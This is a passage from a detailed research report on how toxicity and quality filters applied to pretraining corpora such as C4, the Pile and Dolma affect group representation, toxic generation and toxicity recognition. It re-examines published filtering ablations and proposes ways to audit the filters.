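| C4's word list | 4.2 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| HateBase word list | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Perspective | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| fastText toxicity classifier | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.89 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Quality filter based on Wikipedia | 12.7 | 15.1 | 11.2 | 17.2 |
| Quality filter based on OpenWebText | 33.1 | 44.6 | 33.4 | 42.6 |

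Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filters that reduce harmful text also reduce the representation of vulnerable groups. The table supports this for women, though the effect is small. C4's word list removes mentions of Western women at nearly twice the rate of mentions of Western men, but it removes few mentions overall, so women's share of all mentions falls only from 21.5% to 21.2%. The evidence on origin is mixed, since the same list removes fewer mentions of post-colonial men than of Western men.

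Part of the loss is also intended. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the toxicity filters removed, though it was not among the most common before filtering.

The two quality filters have the opposite effect on gender from the toxicity filter. They remove more mentions of men, and the one based on OpenWebText raises women's share from 21.5% to 24.7%. An audit of the toxicity filter alone would miss this larger shift.

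This experiment also helps show whether quality filters remove toxic text. The Wikipedia-based filter kept 85% of all sentences but at least 90.5% of those that the word lists or toxicity classifiers had flagged. The OpenWebText-based filter kept 55% of all sentences and 69.3% of the flagged ones. By the audit formula, the toxic share rose by at least 6% with the first filter and by about a quarter with the second. These results measure the effect more directly than the averages Longpre and colleagues report, but they cover only text that names well-known people.

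### What the loss could do to a model

Xu and colleagues tested how well GPT-2 handles minority dialects and identity mentions after detoxification, which means reducing a model's toxic output. They applied four methods after pretraining, so the study did not test corpus filtering. The method closest to filtering was further training on non-toxic comments. Two others steered the output, one with a toxicity classifier and the other with a second model. The fourth generated ten continuations and returned the least toxic.

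Perplexity is higher the worse a model predicts a text. With one steering method, PPLM, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on non-toxic tweets in White-aligned English and by a factor of 4.3 on non-toxic tweets that mention a minority. In pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in White-aligned English, the original model's perplexity was about three times as high on the African American version. With another method, GeDi, at its strongest setting, it was almost 400 times as high.

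Crowdworkers also noticed the difference when they compared continuations from the detoxified models with those from the original GPT-2. They preferred GeDi's continuations for staying on topic only half as often when the prompt was in African American English. Welbl and colleagues, who filtered the training corpus itself, also found that their models covered text by and about marginalized groups less well.

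This could matter for safety as well as fairness. If a group's name appears mostly in insults in the training data, the model might treat the name as a sign of abuse, then flag or refuse harmless text about the group. A moderation system built on that model could remove harmless posts by the people it was meant to protect.

None of the studies above tests that link. Xu and colleagues measured how well the models predicted and generated text, not whether they mistook harmless mentions for abuse. Dodge and colleagues state that models trained on filtered text will do poorly on text from and about minorities, but they did not train one to check. The link is an inference from toxicity classifiers, which seem to make this mistake when their training data is lopsided. To test it, researchers could pretrain two models on corpora that differ only in the number of harmless mentions of a group, train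 both to recognize toxicity, and compare how often each flags harmless mentions as toxic.

A good reply to the whole complaint is that unfiltered text also contains a lot of abuse of these same groups. Most of the "lesbian" and "gay" pages that Dodge and colleagues read were not harmless. The native speakers who rated pages for *Data Caricatures* found more stereotyping and inappropriate text in the version of C4 made without the word list, although they agreed little with one another on those two questions. A toxicity filter that removes a larger share of the abuse than of the harmless text leaves fewer mentions of a group, but a higher proportion of them are harmless. This could make the model less likely to confuse harmless mentions with abuse.

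### Comparing keep rates for non-toxic text

The auditor therefore sets aside the toxic pages in the sample, groups the rest by dialect or identity mention, and compares the filter's keep rates across the groups.

Suppose a sample has 1,000 pages that mention a sexual orientation, of which 400 are toxic, and 50,000 other pages, of which 2,000 are toxic. The table shows two invented toxicity filters, A and B, and an invented quality filter, C.

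| | Filter A | Filter B | Filter C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic pages kept, in both groups | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Non-toxic pages kept, with a mention | 95% | 70% | 30% |
| Non-toxic pages kept, without a mention | 95% | 95% | 50% |
| All pages kept, with a mention | 61% | 46% | 38% |
| All pages kept, without a mention | 92% | 92% | 50% |
| Toxic share of pages with a mention, after filtering | 7% | 9% | 53% |

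Filter A keeps 61% of the pages with a mention and 92% of the others only because more of the pages with a mention are toxic. It treats harmless pages in the two groups identically, so the gap is not evidence of bias. Dodge and colleagues report removal rates of 42% and 6.2% for two dialects, but these rates cover all pages, both toxic and harmless, so they can't show how much of the gap between the dialects comes from a difference in toxicity.

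Filter B discriminates, since it discards 30% of the harmless pages with a mention and 5% of the harmless pages without one. It still lowers the toxic share of the pages with a mention from 40% to 9%. Filter C raises that share to 53% because it discards a higher proportion of the harmless pages with a mention than of the toxic ones. If models learn to confuse mention with abuse, a filter like C is the more likely cause, and an auditor would have to check the quality filter to find this.

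People who know the dialect should decide which pages are toxic. If the auditor uses Perspective instead, harmless pages that Perspective flags as toxic drop out of the comparison, and a toxicity filter with the same bias will seem fair. People should also check the dialect labels, because automatic ones are often wrong. Identity mentions are easier to find because a keyword search is enough.

A random sample would contain too few of the relevant pages. According to *Data Caricatures*, about 0.11% of pages in the version of C4 made without the word-list filter carry the African American English label. An auditor would need roughly 550,000 random pages to find 600 with that label, and most of those might be mislabelled. Searching the corpus for candidates and sampling each group separately takes less work and does not distort the keep rates within a group. With 600 confirmed non-toxic pages,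 the margin of error on a keep rate of 70% is about four percentage points.

Finally, the auditor should compare pages of similar topic and length. Otherwise, a difference between lyrics and news articles could be mistaken for a difference between dialects. Paired texts, like the tweets that Xu and colleagues used, control for content more tightly. The auditor can score both versions with the same classifier, and any consistent difference must come from the wording. Tweets are too short to test rules such as Gopher's, which would reject both versions for having fewer than 50 words.

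## What each filter did to the trained model in the 2023 ablations

An audit can show whether a quality filter raises the toxic share of a corpus, but finding out how that affects a model requires training one. Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models for their 2023 study, most of them for ablations, experiments that change one ingredient, such as a filter, and hold the rest fixed. To test filters, they pretrained one model on an unfiltered corpus and others on filtered versions of it, then gave them all the same tests.

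In the 2023 ablations, the quality filter made the model produce toxic text more often and, at most settings, recognize it slightly better. The toxicity filter made the model produce toxic text less often but also recognize it less well. The first result contradicts the common summary that quality filters clean a corpus and so make the model less toxic.

### How the experiment worked

The models have 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. That was small even in 2023, but the researchers had to pretrain each model from scratch. They started from the same two corpora they had analyzed, the Pile and C4 without its word-list filter.

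"A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data" applied the GLaM/PaLM quality classifier to C4 at four thresholds. The classifier gives the pages it rates worst scores near 1, so a threshold of 0.975 removes only the worst-scoring 9% of the text, while 0.7 removes more than half. For toxicity, the study removed documents that Perspective scored above 0.95, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3, and tested C4's original word list separately. It trained models on toxicity-filtered versions of both C4 and the Pile, but on quality-filtered versions of C4 only.

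The 2023 ablations also included runs on C4 with each filter reversed. The inverse quality filter removed the best-scoring 27% of the text, and the inverse toxicity filter removed the least toxic 8%. These runs help test explanations of the main results. For example, if a model becomes more toxic because it has seen fewer bad pages, removing good pages should not have the same effect.

Every model trained for 88,064 steps, with 4,096 passages of 512 tokens per step. The filtered models therefore got as much training as the others, but on fewer distinct pages. Unfiltered C4 has 226 billion tokens, and training covered about four fifths of it. The version with the strictest quality filter has 103 billion, so training went over it nearly twice.

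To measure toxic generation, the researchers had each model continue two sets of prompts straight after pretraining. The first set, RealToxicityPrompts, consists of excerpts from OpenWebText, some toxic and some not. Each model wrote 25 continuations per prompt, sampling each token from the 40 most likely. A continuation counted as toxic if Perspective scored it at 0.5 or higher, and the result is the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. The second set consists of templates that mention a gender, race or religion. For these, each model wrote 50 continuations per prompt, and the result is the average share that were toxic.

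The two measures give very different numbers. The model trained on unfiltered C4 wrote at least one toxic continuation for 42% of the non-toxic prompts in RealToxicityPrompts. If all those prompts were equally likely to produce a toxic continuation, only about 2% of the continuations would be toxic. On the identity templates, the figure was between 3% and 4%.

To measure toxicity recognition, the researchers fine-tuned (further trained) each model separately on three collections of labelled examples. Social Bias Frames covers offensive remarks and the stereotypes they imply. Toxigen covers subtle hostility toward minority groups. DynaHate contains examples written to fool a classifier, collected in successive rounds, and the researchers tested on the third and fourth. On the scale used, 50 is equivalent to guessing, and 100 means the model gave every toxic example a higher toxicity score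 than every harmless one.

Finally, they averaged the percentage changes from the unfiltered model into one score for recognition and one for generation. A toxic generation score of +10 therefore means the measured rates rose by about a tenth, not by ten percentage points. The two DynaHate rounds count separately, so DynaHate makes up half of the recognition score.

### What happened on C4

The table also includes a score for question answering, which the researchers used to measure general ability.

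| Filter | Text kept | Toxicity recognition | Toxic generation | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Quality, 0.975 | 90.6% | −0.1 | +7.3 | +2.5 |
| Quality, 0.95 | 83.9% | +1.1 | +10.4 | +1.0 |
| Quality, 0.9 | 73.3% | +1.2 | +11.1 | +1.2 |
| Quality, 0.7 | 45.6% | +1.8 | +9.6 | +0.7 |
| Inverse quality | 73.3% | −0.9 | +9.7 | −3.1 |
| Toxicity, 0.95 | 97.7% | −0.7 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
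| Toxicity, 0.9 | 94.9% | −0.9 | −9.0 | −0.7 |
| Toxicity, 0.7 | 85.8% | −1.6 | −23.8 | −1.2 |
| Toxicity, 0.5 | 75.8% | −1.8 | −35.0 | −2.0 |
| Toxicity, 0.3 | 60.8% | −5.2 | −52.1 | −2.7 |
| Word list | 78.6% | −1.8 | −25.6 | not reported |
| Inverse toxicity | 92.2% | +1.4 | +15.6 | +1.7 |

All three measures of toxic generation rose at all four quality thresholds. With the strictest filter, the share of non-toxic prompts that drew a toxic continuation rose from 41.8% to 44.7%, and the share of toxic prompts that did so rose from 84.1% to 86.5%. On the identity templates, toxic continuations rose from 3.4% to 4.0%. The changes are modest, and the margins of error on the identity templates overlap.

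The model's ability to identify toxicity rose at three of the four thresholds and barely changed at the mildest. Longpre and colleagues wrote in the caption to their full quality-filter results that quality filtering decreases this ability, but the numbers under the caption are mostly increases, and the main text and the chart of the same results also describe an increase. The caption looks like a copying error, because its wording closely matches that of the toxicity-filter table. The error remains in the 2024 conference version.

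Later papers tend to repeat only the findings on toxicity filters. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, accurately reports that toxicity filtering reduces toxic generation but makes the model worse at generalizing and at identifying toxic text. A reader who assumes the same of quality filtering would be wrong, and there is little other research to correct that assumption. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024), a paper on cleaning openly licensed training text, notes that few studies have looked at how toxicity filters affect models.

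### The trade-off between generation and recognition

The toxicity filters greatly reduced toxic generation, and only the strictest setting did much harm to the model's ability to recognize toxic text. Filtering at a threshold of 0.5 reduced toxic generation by 35% and the recognition score by 1.8%. Tightening the threshold to 0.3 lowered toxic generation by another 17 points and recognition by another 3.4. This last step added about half as much reduction in toxic generation as all the earlier steps combined, with almost twice the loss in recognition.

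DynaHate's third and fourth rounds accounted for 85% of that loss. With the strictest filter instead of none, the score fell from 89.0 to 82.1 on the third round and from 84.2 to 75.6 on the fourth, but only from 91.2 to 89.4 on Social Bias Frames and from 91.1 to 90.2 on Toxigen.

The drop on DynaHate may have happened because a model needs to see a lot of open abuse to catch examples written to evade a classifier. Perspective often misses subtle hostility like Toxigen's, so the filter may have left plenty of it in the corpus. But the DynaHate drop was also sudden, with the fourth-round score still at 81.9 at a threshold of 0.5. On the Pile, where the strictest filter removed about as much text, that score fell only from 84.1 to 81.3. The drop may be specific to C4 or to a single training run.

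Toxic generation was 52% lower, but the model trained with the strictest filter still produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts for 55% of toxic prompts. The researchers used Perspective both to filter the corpus and to score the output, so the filtered models may have improved mainly on the kinds of toxicity that Perspective detects.

Toxicity filters had less effect on the Pile. The strictest one kept 60.1% of the text and lowered toxic generation by 31.1%, with a 2.7% loss in recognition. On toxic prompts, the word list did slightly better than this filter even though it removed less text. Document length might explain the difference, though the study did not test this. The Pile's documents are on average 2.4 times as long as C4's, and a classifier that gives a whole document one score can miss a toxic passage in a long one, whereas a word list checks every word.

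The inverse toxicity filter gave the best recognition of any toxicity setting on every collection, but also the largest rise in toxic generation. That rise was 15.6%, which is surprising because, by the audit formula, removing 7.8% of a corpus can raise its toxic share by at most 8.5%. Toxic generation may grow faster than the toxic share, or very mild text may help keep a model's output mild, so that losing it matters more than its volume suggests. Some of the gap could also be chance.

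### Question answering

Quality filters improved the models in this study, as developers who use them expect. The researchers fine-tuned each model on Natural Questions, a standard question-answering dataset, then tested it on 27 datasets grouped by subject. The average score rose at every quality threshold, with the largest gain at the mildest, and fell at every toxicity threshold below 0.95.

Longpre and colleagues suggest that toxicity filtering may hurt question answering simply because it leaves less text. The table gives some reason to doubt this. The quality filter at 0.9 removed slightly more of C4 than the toxicity filter at 0.5, yet it raised the score by 1.2%, while the toxicity filter lowered it by 2.0%. What a filter removes clearly matters as well as how much. But a quality filter removes a lot of text that was of little use, so the comparison doesn't show that toxic pages are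 especially valuable. Testing that would require removing a random quarter of C4 and checking whether the score fell by less than 2%.

The quality filter raised scores in subjects other than those its classifier favors. At the mildest threshold, scores on academic and biomedical questions rose by more than 6%. Scores on the one collection of questions about stories fell at every threshold, by 2.2% at the mildest and 6.7% at the strictest. The inverse quality filter, which removes the most bookish and encyclopaedic pages, raised scores on the same collection by 2.1%.

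Longpre and colleagues give the wrong average for the toxicity filter at 0.5 in a condensed table in the 2024 version and on their poster. The −2.7 listed there is the average for the filter at 0.3. In the full results, the average at 0.5 is −2.0, or −2.1 without the story questions.

The general benefit of quality filtering may not last as models grow. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), models trained on unfiltered Common Crawl text had lower prediction error than models trained on filtered versions, provided they were large enough and trained long enough. If this result holds, developers with a lot of computing power would have less reason to accept the rise in toxic generation that Longpre and colleagues found with quality filtering.

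### Removing one source at a time from the Pile

A filter removes a little of every kind of text, so it is hard to tell which kind a model learned from. The Pile labels its sources, which allows a cleaner test. Longpre and colleagues sorted those sources into nine groups and trained a separate model with each group left out.

| Source removed | Text kept | Toxicity recognition | Toxic generation | Question answering |
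|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 93.1% | −1.3 | −6.2 | −2.7 |
| OpenWebText | 93.1% | −1.5 | −5.2 | −1.4 |
| Common Crawl | 73.1% | −1.9 | −2.1 | −4.8 |
| Academic papers | 87.1% | 0.0 | −1.2 | +0.2 |
| Biomedical papers | 85.1% | −0.2 | −0.2 | −1.2 |
| Chat logs, emails and subtitles | 98.8% | +0.1 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Code and mathematics | 80.9% | +0.2 | +0.6 | −0.1 |
| Legal documents | 91.0% | −0.4 | +0.8 | −0.6 |
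| Wikipedia | 97.9% | −0.4 | +4.2 | −0.3 |

Removing Books, OpenWebText or Common Crawl reduced toxic generation, and the model's ability to recognize toxic text, more than removing any other source did. It also made the model worse at answering questions. These three sources had the most toxic text in the corpus analysis. Toxic generation and recognition seem to come largely from the same pages, so a developer can't easily remove the text behind one without losing the text behind the other.

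Removing books, which make up about 7% of the text, cut toxic generation three times as much as removing Common Crawl, which makes up 27%. The OpenWebText result is harder to interpret because the RealToxicityPrompts excerpts come from an earlier collection of the same kind. A model that never trained on such pages may be less likely to continue a toxic excerpt with more toxic text, even if it is no less toxic on other prompts.

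Wikipedia was the only source whose removal clearly raised toxic generation. It makes up only 2% of the text, but without it, the share of non-toxic prompts that drew a toxic continuation rose from 45.4% to 49.4%. This fits the idea that very mild text helps keep a model's output mild. A model trained on an encyclopaedia might learn that a neutral passage usually stays neutral.

Removing code and mathematics cut the Pile by 19% but changed both toxicity scores by less than 1%. Losing text does not by itself make a model more toxic, so it can't explain why the quality filter raised toxic generation by 7% to 11% on C4.

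### Why the quality filter might have raised toxic generation

Books score high for both quality and toxicity, so a quality filter could keep explicit fiction while discarding harmless spam. Removing books from the Pile made the trained model generate less toxic text but also made it worse at recognizing toxicity.

The researchers tested the quality filter on C4, which consists entirely of web pages. Some of those pages are fiction, but the models trained on filtered data got worse at questions about stories, which would be surprising if filtering had increased the share of fiction. The inverse quality filter, which removes the text rated highest in quality, raised toxic generation by 9.7%. It should have lowered toxic generation if the most toxic text were at the top of the quality range.

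Another possibility is that the quality filter produced a more capable language model, which should be better both at telling an insult from a joke and at continuing a hostile passage in the same tone. Much of the C4 table fits this explanation. The inverse toxicity filter raised all three scores, and the stricter toxicity filters lowered them.

But the gains in question answering and in recognizing toxic text didn't rise together. Question answering improved most at the mildest quality threshold, where recognition didn't improve at all, and improved least at the strictest, where recognition improved most. Greater ability can't explain the toxicity of the model trained with the inverse quality filter, which was worse at both tasks yet about as toxic as the models trained on the best-scoring pages.

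Longpre and colleagues conclude more generally that a single quality score mixes several properties of a text, so different parts of the scale can affect a model in different ways. They advise developers to use more than one measure of quality. Their conclusion is surely right, but it would be compatible with almost any result. To explain the results, it would have to specify which properties matter and where on the scale they lie.

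If C4's toxic text were concentrated in the middle of the quality range, with mostly advertisements and gibberish at the bottom and mostly encyclopaedic prose at the top, removing either end would raise the toxic share of what remains.

A rough calculation shows how unevenly toxic text would have to be spread across C4's quality scores. The quality filter at 0.9 and the inverse quality filter both keep 73.3% of the text. If toxic generation rises in proportion to the toxic share, the quality filter's +11.1 means that it kept about 81% of the toxic text, and the inverse filter's +9.7 means that it kept about 80%. The worst-scoring 27% of C4 would then hold 19% of the toxic text, the best-scoring 27% would hold 20%, and the middle 47% would hold the remaining 61%.

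That imbalance is not extreme. It is consistent with the corpus analysis, which found little difference in toxicity between low-quality and high-quality documents, and with the effect of removing Wikipedia from the Pile. Anyone with the classifier could check this by sorting C4 into bands by quality score and measuring the toxic share of each. If the middle bands were no more toxic than the ends, that would rule out this explanation.

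Some evidence also counts against it. The Pile's biomedical papers, academic papers and code have low quality scores and little abuse, as the bottom of C4 supposedly does, but removing them hardly changed toxic generation. Perhaps such specialized text doesn't affect how a model continues an everyday prompt, while advertisements do.

The inverse result may need no special explanation. All five quality scores use the same unfiltered model as their baseline. If that model was by chance less toxic than usual, every model compared with it would look more toxic, whichever end of the quality scale its filter had removed.

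The study's data best support the claim that books and general web pages teach a model both to produce toxic text and to recognize it. They give some support to the idea that a more capable model does more of both. They do not show why the quality filter raised toxic generation. Removing high-quality pages also raised it, so an explanation based only on the removal of low-quality pages would have to account for that result too.

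### The advice to put recognition first

Longpre and colleagues conclude that pretraining should teach models to recognize toxic text, and that developers should deal with toxic generation later, through instruction tuning (further training on requests paired with good answers) and methods that steer a model's output during generation. They recommend inverse toxicity filters to developers who care most about performance on toxic text.

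The models trained on heavily filtered text still recognized toxicity less well after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on labelled examples, so later training did not make up for what the filter had removed. But several other research groups have reduced toxic generation after pretraining. If developers can reduce toxic generation later but cannot restore toxicity recognition, it makes sense to preserve recognition first when filtering the pretraining data.

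The argument is weaker because the researchers did not apply any of those later methods to their own models. They showed that filtering makes a model worse at recognizing toxic text, but their evidence for the later methods comes from studies of different models. They also write that the effects of their data choices "cannot be easily erased by subsequent finetuning". They were referring to the results they measured after fine-tuning, but if a tendency to produce toxic text is also hard to erase, that is a reason to filter such text out.

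Filtering C4 for toxicity at a threshold of 0.5 cut the trained model's toxic generation by 35% and reduced its ability to recognize toxic text by 1.8%. That looks like a good trade-off for a writing assistant or a children's tutor. A company that also needs to moderate posts could train a separate model to detect abuse. Longpre and colleagues say that the choice of filter should depend on the model's intended use.

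Developers can also filter the corpus and then use other methods on the same model. When Welbl and colleagues combined all three of their methods, including corpus filtering, in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), they had only three samples left in the highest toxicity band to show to human raters. But filtering the corpus moderately lowered accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of whether a model can use information from much earlier in a passage, so the combination has a drawback.

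The objection is stronger when a developer releases a base model that anyone can download, because later training protects only the people who use the later version. A filtered base model at least starts out milder, though it may not stay that way. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that removing text related to biological threats gave models a safeguard that was hard to undo, but that filtering does not seem to give lasting protection against toxicity.

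A developer who wants a model to recognize toxic text might not need an inverse toxicity filter, which removes mild text. An ordinary quality filter seems to improve recognition about as much, with a smaller rise in toxic generation. Averaged over the four recognition tests, the model trained with the strictest quality filter scored 90.3, and the one trained with the inverse toxicity filter scored 90.1. The quality-filtered model was also less toxic on all three generation measures. For example, it produced toxic continuations for 44.7% of non-toxic prompts, compared with 49.6% for the other model. The comparison is loose because the reported baseline scores differ slightly between the two sets of experiments.

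The study does not test a quality filter and a toxicity filter together, although many developers use both. The quality filter's gain in recognition might offset the toxicity filter's loss while most of the reduction in toxic generation remained. Or the gain might depend on pages that the toxicity filter would remove. Training a model with both filters would have shown which of these happens, since their separate effects can't simply be added up.

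## Judging how far the ablation results can be trusted

Each toxic generation score in the 2023 ablations averages three measurements of a single trained model. The +9.6 for the strictest quality filter could therefore come from the filter, one unusual measurement, or chance. Longpre and colleagues published enough detail to estimate how much each contributes.

### Taking the +9.6 apart

| | Unfiltered C4 | Quality filter, 0.7 | Relative change |
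|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic prompts | 84.1% | 86.5% | +2.9% |
| Non-toxic prompts | 41.8% | 44.7% | +6.9% |
| Identity prompts | 3.4% | 4.0% | +17.6% |

These changes average 9.1% rather than 9.6%, probably because the published rates are rounded. The identity prompts account for nearly two thirds of the total because their rate started at only 3.4%, which makes a rise of 0.6 percentage points a large relative increase. The rise on non-toxic prompts is almost five times as large in percentage points but adds less than half as much to the score.

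The identity result is also uncertain. The 95% margins of error are 0.6 points for the unfiltered model and 0.8 for the filtered one. If the two errors are independent, the difference between the models is 0.6 points with a margin of about 1.0, which is compatible with no change or even a small fall. Without the identity prompts, the score would be about +5.

### Two results for unfiltered C4

Longpre and colleagues report results for unfiltered C4 twice, once alongside the toxicity filters and once alongside the quality filters, and the scores differ. The two rows may come from two pretraining runs or from one model tested twice. From the first row to the second, the score on Social Bias Frames rises from 91.2 to 93.1, and the score on DynaHate's third round falls from 89.0 to 87.4. Both gaps are about as large as the quality filter's reported effect on toxicity recognition.

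These gaps mostly cancel in the average, so the recognition gain from the strictest quality filter is +1.6 against the first row and +1.8 against the second. Toxic generation depends much more on the choice of row, because the rate on identity prompts is 3.9% in the first and 3.4% in the second. The last column of this table recalculates each score using the other row as the baseline:

| Filter | Published score | Score with the other baseline |
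|---|---|---|
| Quality, 0.975 | +7.3 | +2.8 |
| Quality, 0.95 | +10.4 | +5.0 |
| Quality, 0.9 | +11.1 | +6.0 |
| Quality, 0.7 | +9.6 | +3.9 |
| Inverse quality | +9.7 | +4.4 |
| Toxicity, 0.95 | 0.0 | +5.1 |
| Toxicity, 0.5 | −35.0 | −32.6 |
| Toxicity, 0.3 | −52.1 | −50.6 |

The 3.9% baseline is more believable than the 3.4% one. The mildest toxicity filter removed only 2.3% of C4, so training on the filtered data nearly repeats the unfiltered run, and the resulting model's rate on identity prompts was also 3.9%. With the 3.4% baseline, removing the most toxic pages would appear to raise toxic generation by 5%. The quality filter's effect is therefore probably closer to 3–6% than to the published 7–11%.

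The effect of the stricter toxicity filters barely depends on the baseline. On C4, all three measures of toxic generation fell at each step as the researchers tightened the threshold from 0.95 to 0.3. With the strictest filter, the toxic generation rate on identity prompts was 1.2% ± 0.3, far below either baseline.

### How much results vary between runs

The researchers trained one model per condition. They acknowledge this limit and say that repeating the runs would have cost too much. Some of their results still give a rough idea of the noise.

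On the Pile, tightening the toxicity filter from 0.9 to 0.7 raised the toxic-prompt rate from 80.4% to 83.3%, even though it left less toxic text in the corpus. This 2.9-point rise is larger than the 2.4-point rise that the strictest quality filter produced on C4, so the C4 rise on toxic prompts could easily be noise.

Results on non-toxic prompts look steadier. Four models, each trained without one of the Pile's legal documents, academic papers, biomedical papers or code, had rates between 46.1% and 46.5%. The quality-filtered C4 models had rates between 44.0% and 46.0%, compared with 41.8% for unfiltered C4 in both rows and 41.9% with the mildest toxicity filter. These results are the best evidence that the quality filter has a real effect.

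The increases at the four thresholds are all measured against the same unfiltered model, though, so they are not four independent confirmations. If the filter did nothing, the unfiltered model would still have a one-in-five chance of having the lowest rate of the five models.

A newer study, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), measured variation between runs directly, though for a different behavior. The researchers used models with a billion parameters pretrained on 25 corpora, with three models per corpus that differed only in the random seed that sets the starting weights and the order of the text. They gave all the models the same safety training and measured how often each one failed to refuse harmful requests.

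The corpus accounted for 49% of the variation between models in refusal after safety training, and the pretraining run for 32%. When Chang and colleagues compared two corpora using one model from each, they got the wrong order 23.4% of the time, judged against the averages of all the models. Toxic generation by a base model is a different measure, so these percentages don't apply to it, but they do show that a small difference between two single models is weak evidence about the corpora.

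### Limits that more runs would not remove

Heavy filtering makes a model train on the same pages more often, but this repetition can't be the main reason toxic generation rose. Toxic generation also rose in the model trained with the mildest quality filter, which left about 205 billion tokens. Training used roughly 185 billion, so that model didn't need to repeat any data.

Repetition could still affect the results for the stricter settings. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, unfiltered text did better than filtered text only after enough passes over the same pool. The ranking of filters can therefore change with the number of passes, and the 2023 ablations did not vary that number separately.

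The recognition tests are also limited because Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned each model on labelled examples, whereas many people now just ask a model whether a post is abusive. They suspect that prompting would give similar results, but did not check. Thousands of fine-tuning steps may hide differences in what the models learned during pretraining, and scores near 90 out of 100 leave little room for improvement.

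All the quality results also come from the GLaM/PaLM classifier, and newer classifiers rank text differently. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a set of French and English models, compares how four quality classifiers rank the same documents. FineWeb-Edu's classifier consistently gave a high rank to test questions hidden among the documents, while Gaperon's own classifier did not clearly rank them above the other documents.

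The old and new classifiers both favor text in Wikipedia's style. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) found that reformatting pages in that style would reverse the FineWeb-Edu classifier's decision on about 7% of them, letting in pages it would otherwise reject. The 2023 results are therefore relevant to newer filters, but they aren't enough to predict the size, or even the direction, of those filters' effects.

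The effect of training data can also depend on model size. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compares models trained on FineWeb-Edu with models trained on RefinedWeb, another web corpus, using tests of whether one sentence follows from another. The FineWeb-Edu models were 5.0 points more accurate than the RefinedWeb models at 240 million parameters, but 4.4 points less accurate at 1 billion. Toxicity might not reverse in the same way, but a result from models with 1.5 billion parameters may not hold for much larger ones.

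### An earlier experiment with human raters

The toxicity filter's large effect on generation has support from an independent experiment. Welbl and colleagues, in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4. They removed documents that Perspective scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, which left 85%, 57% and 22% of the corpus. These are the percentages of prompts that drew at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts:

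| | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | No prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard C4 | 87% | 44% | 16% |
| Filtered at 0.2 | 63% | 28% | 9% |
| Filtered at 0.1 | 56% | 20% | 11% |
| Filtered at 0.05 | 41% | 17% | 4% |

The small rise from 9% to 11% without a prompt is another sign of noise, but the overall fall is unmistakable.

Perspective both filtered the corpus and scored the output, as it did for the toxicity filters in 2023, so Welbl and colleagues also had people rate the output. At least three annotators read each of 300 continuations per setting and judged whether it added to the toxicity of the prompt. As Perspective's scores fell, the annotators' average ratings largely fell too, so the improvement was not limited to Perspective's scores.

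However, individual high scores became less reliable. After the strongest measures, people judged most of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be harmless. Of the continuations scoring above 0.5 from the most strictly filtered model, 30.2% contained the word "gay". If a larger share of the flagged output is harmless after filtering, Perspective scores understate how much the filter helped.

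This weakness also affects the quality-filter results. Every identity prompt names a gender, race or religion, and Perspective often mistakes such mentions for abuse. Perspective is therefore least reliable on these prompts, which contribute most to the +9.6. Longpre and colleagues did not have people rate their models' output.

Filtering also made the models less capable. With the strictest filter, accuracy on LAMBADA fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. Prediction error rose by 7% on the least toxic documents and by 34% on the most toxic. Welbl and colleagues also trained a small toxicity classifier on the models' internal representations. With the strictest filter, its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) fell from 0.78 to 0.73. This agrees with the 2023 ablations, where filtering also made models worse at recognizing toxicity, although Welbl and colleagues measured this differently.

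Absolute rates from the two studies aren't comparable. The standard model above, trained on C4 with the word-list filter, had toxic-continuation rates of 87% and 44%. The 2023 model trained with the same word list had rates of 74.7% and 31.8%. This gap of about 12 points is larger than any change that Longpre and colleagues found from a quality filter. Differences in sampling rules, training or the version of Perspective could explain it.

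### Why a toxicity filter improved one model's test scores

In the 2023 ablations, all but the mildest toxicity filter made models worse at answering questions. But when developers built Dolma, an open corpus of three trillion tokens, they found that filtering toxic text improved a model with 1.2 billion parameters. They trained two fastText classifiers on Jigsaw's labelled comments, one for hate and one for sexual content, and compared two thresholds. The permissive threshold removed between 5.5% and 7.3% of the text, and the strict one removed between 29.1% and 34.9%.

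Both filters improved the model's score on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most sensible ending for a short description of an everyday event. The strict filter generally gave better results, but the developers chose the permissive one because they needed the tokens.

The type of test explains part of the conflict. Longpre and colleagues averaged scores across many kinds of questions, and their mild toxicity filters also helped with common-sense questions, the kind closest to HellaSwag. The filter at 0.9 raised the common-sense score by 2.9% but lowered the score on Wikipedia questions by 2.2%. Their stricter filters lowered both scores, so the type of test can't explain why Dolma's strict filter did so well.

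The 2023 filters removed whole documents, but Dolma's removed single sentences, so a long, informative article with one crude quotation would lose only the quotation. Dolma's strict threshold was 0.0004 on a scale from 0 to 1, so low that the filter may have removed a lot of spam and other poor text along with the abuse, and so worked partly as a quality filter. The developers did not test either explanation separately, and they report no effect on toxic generation.

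The quality rules, toxicity filters and deduplication removed largely different text. Two filters that each remove a modest share of a corpus would overlap only a little by chance, so this doesn't prove that the quality rules leave toxic text in. But if those rules removed most of it, their overlap with the toxicity filters should have been obvious.

### Models trained on DCLM and FineWeb-Edu

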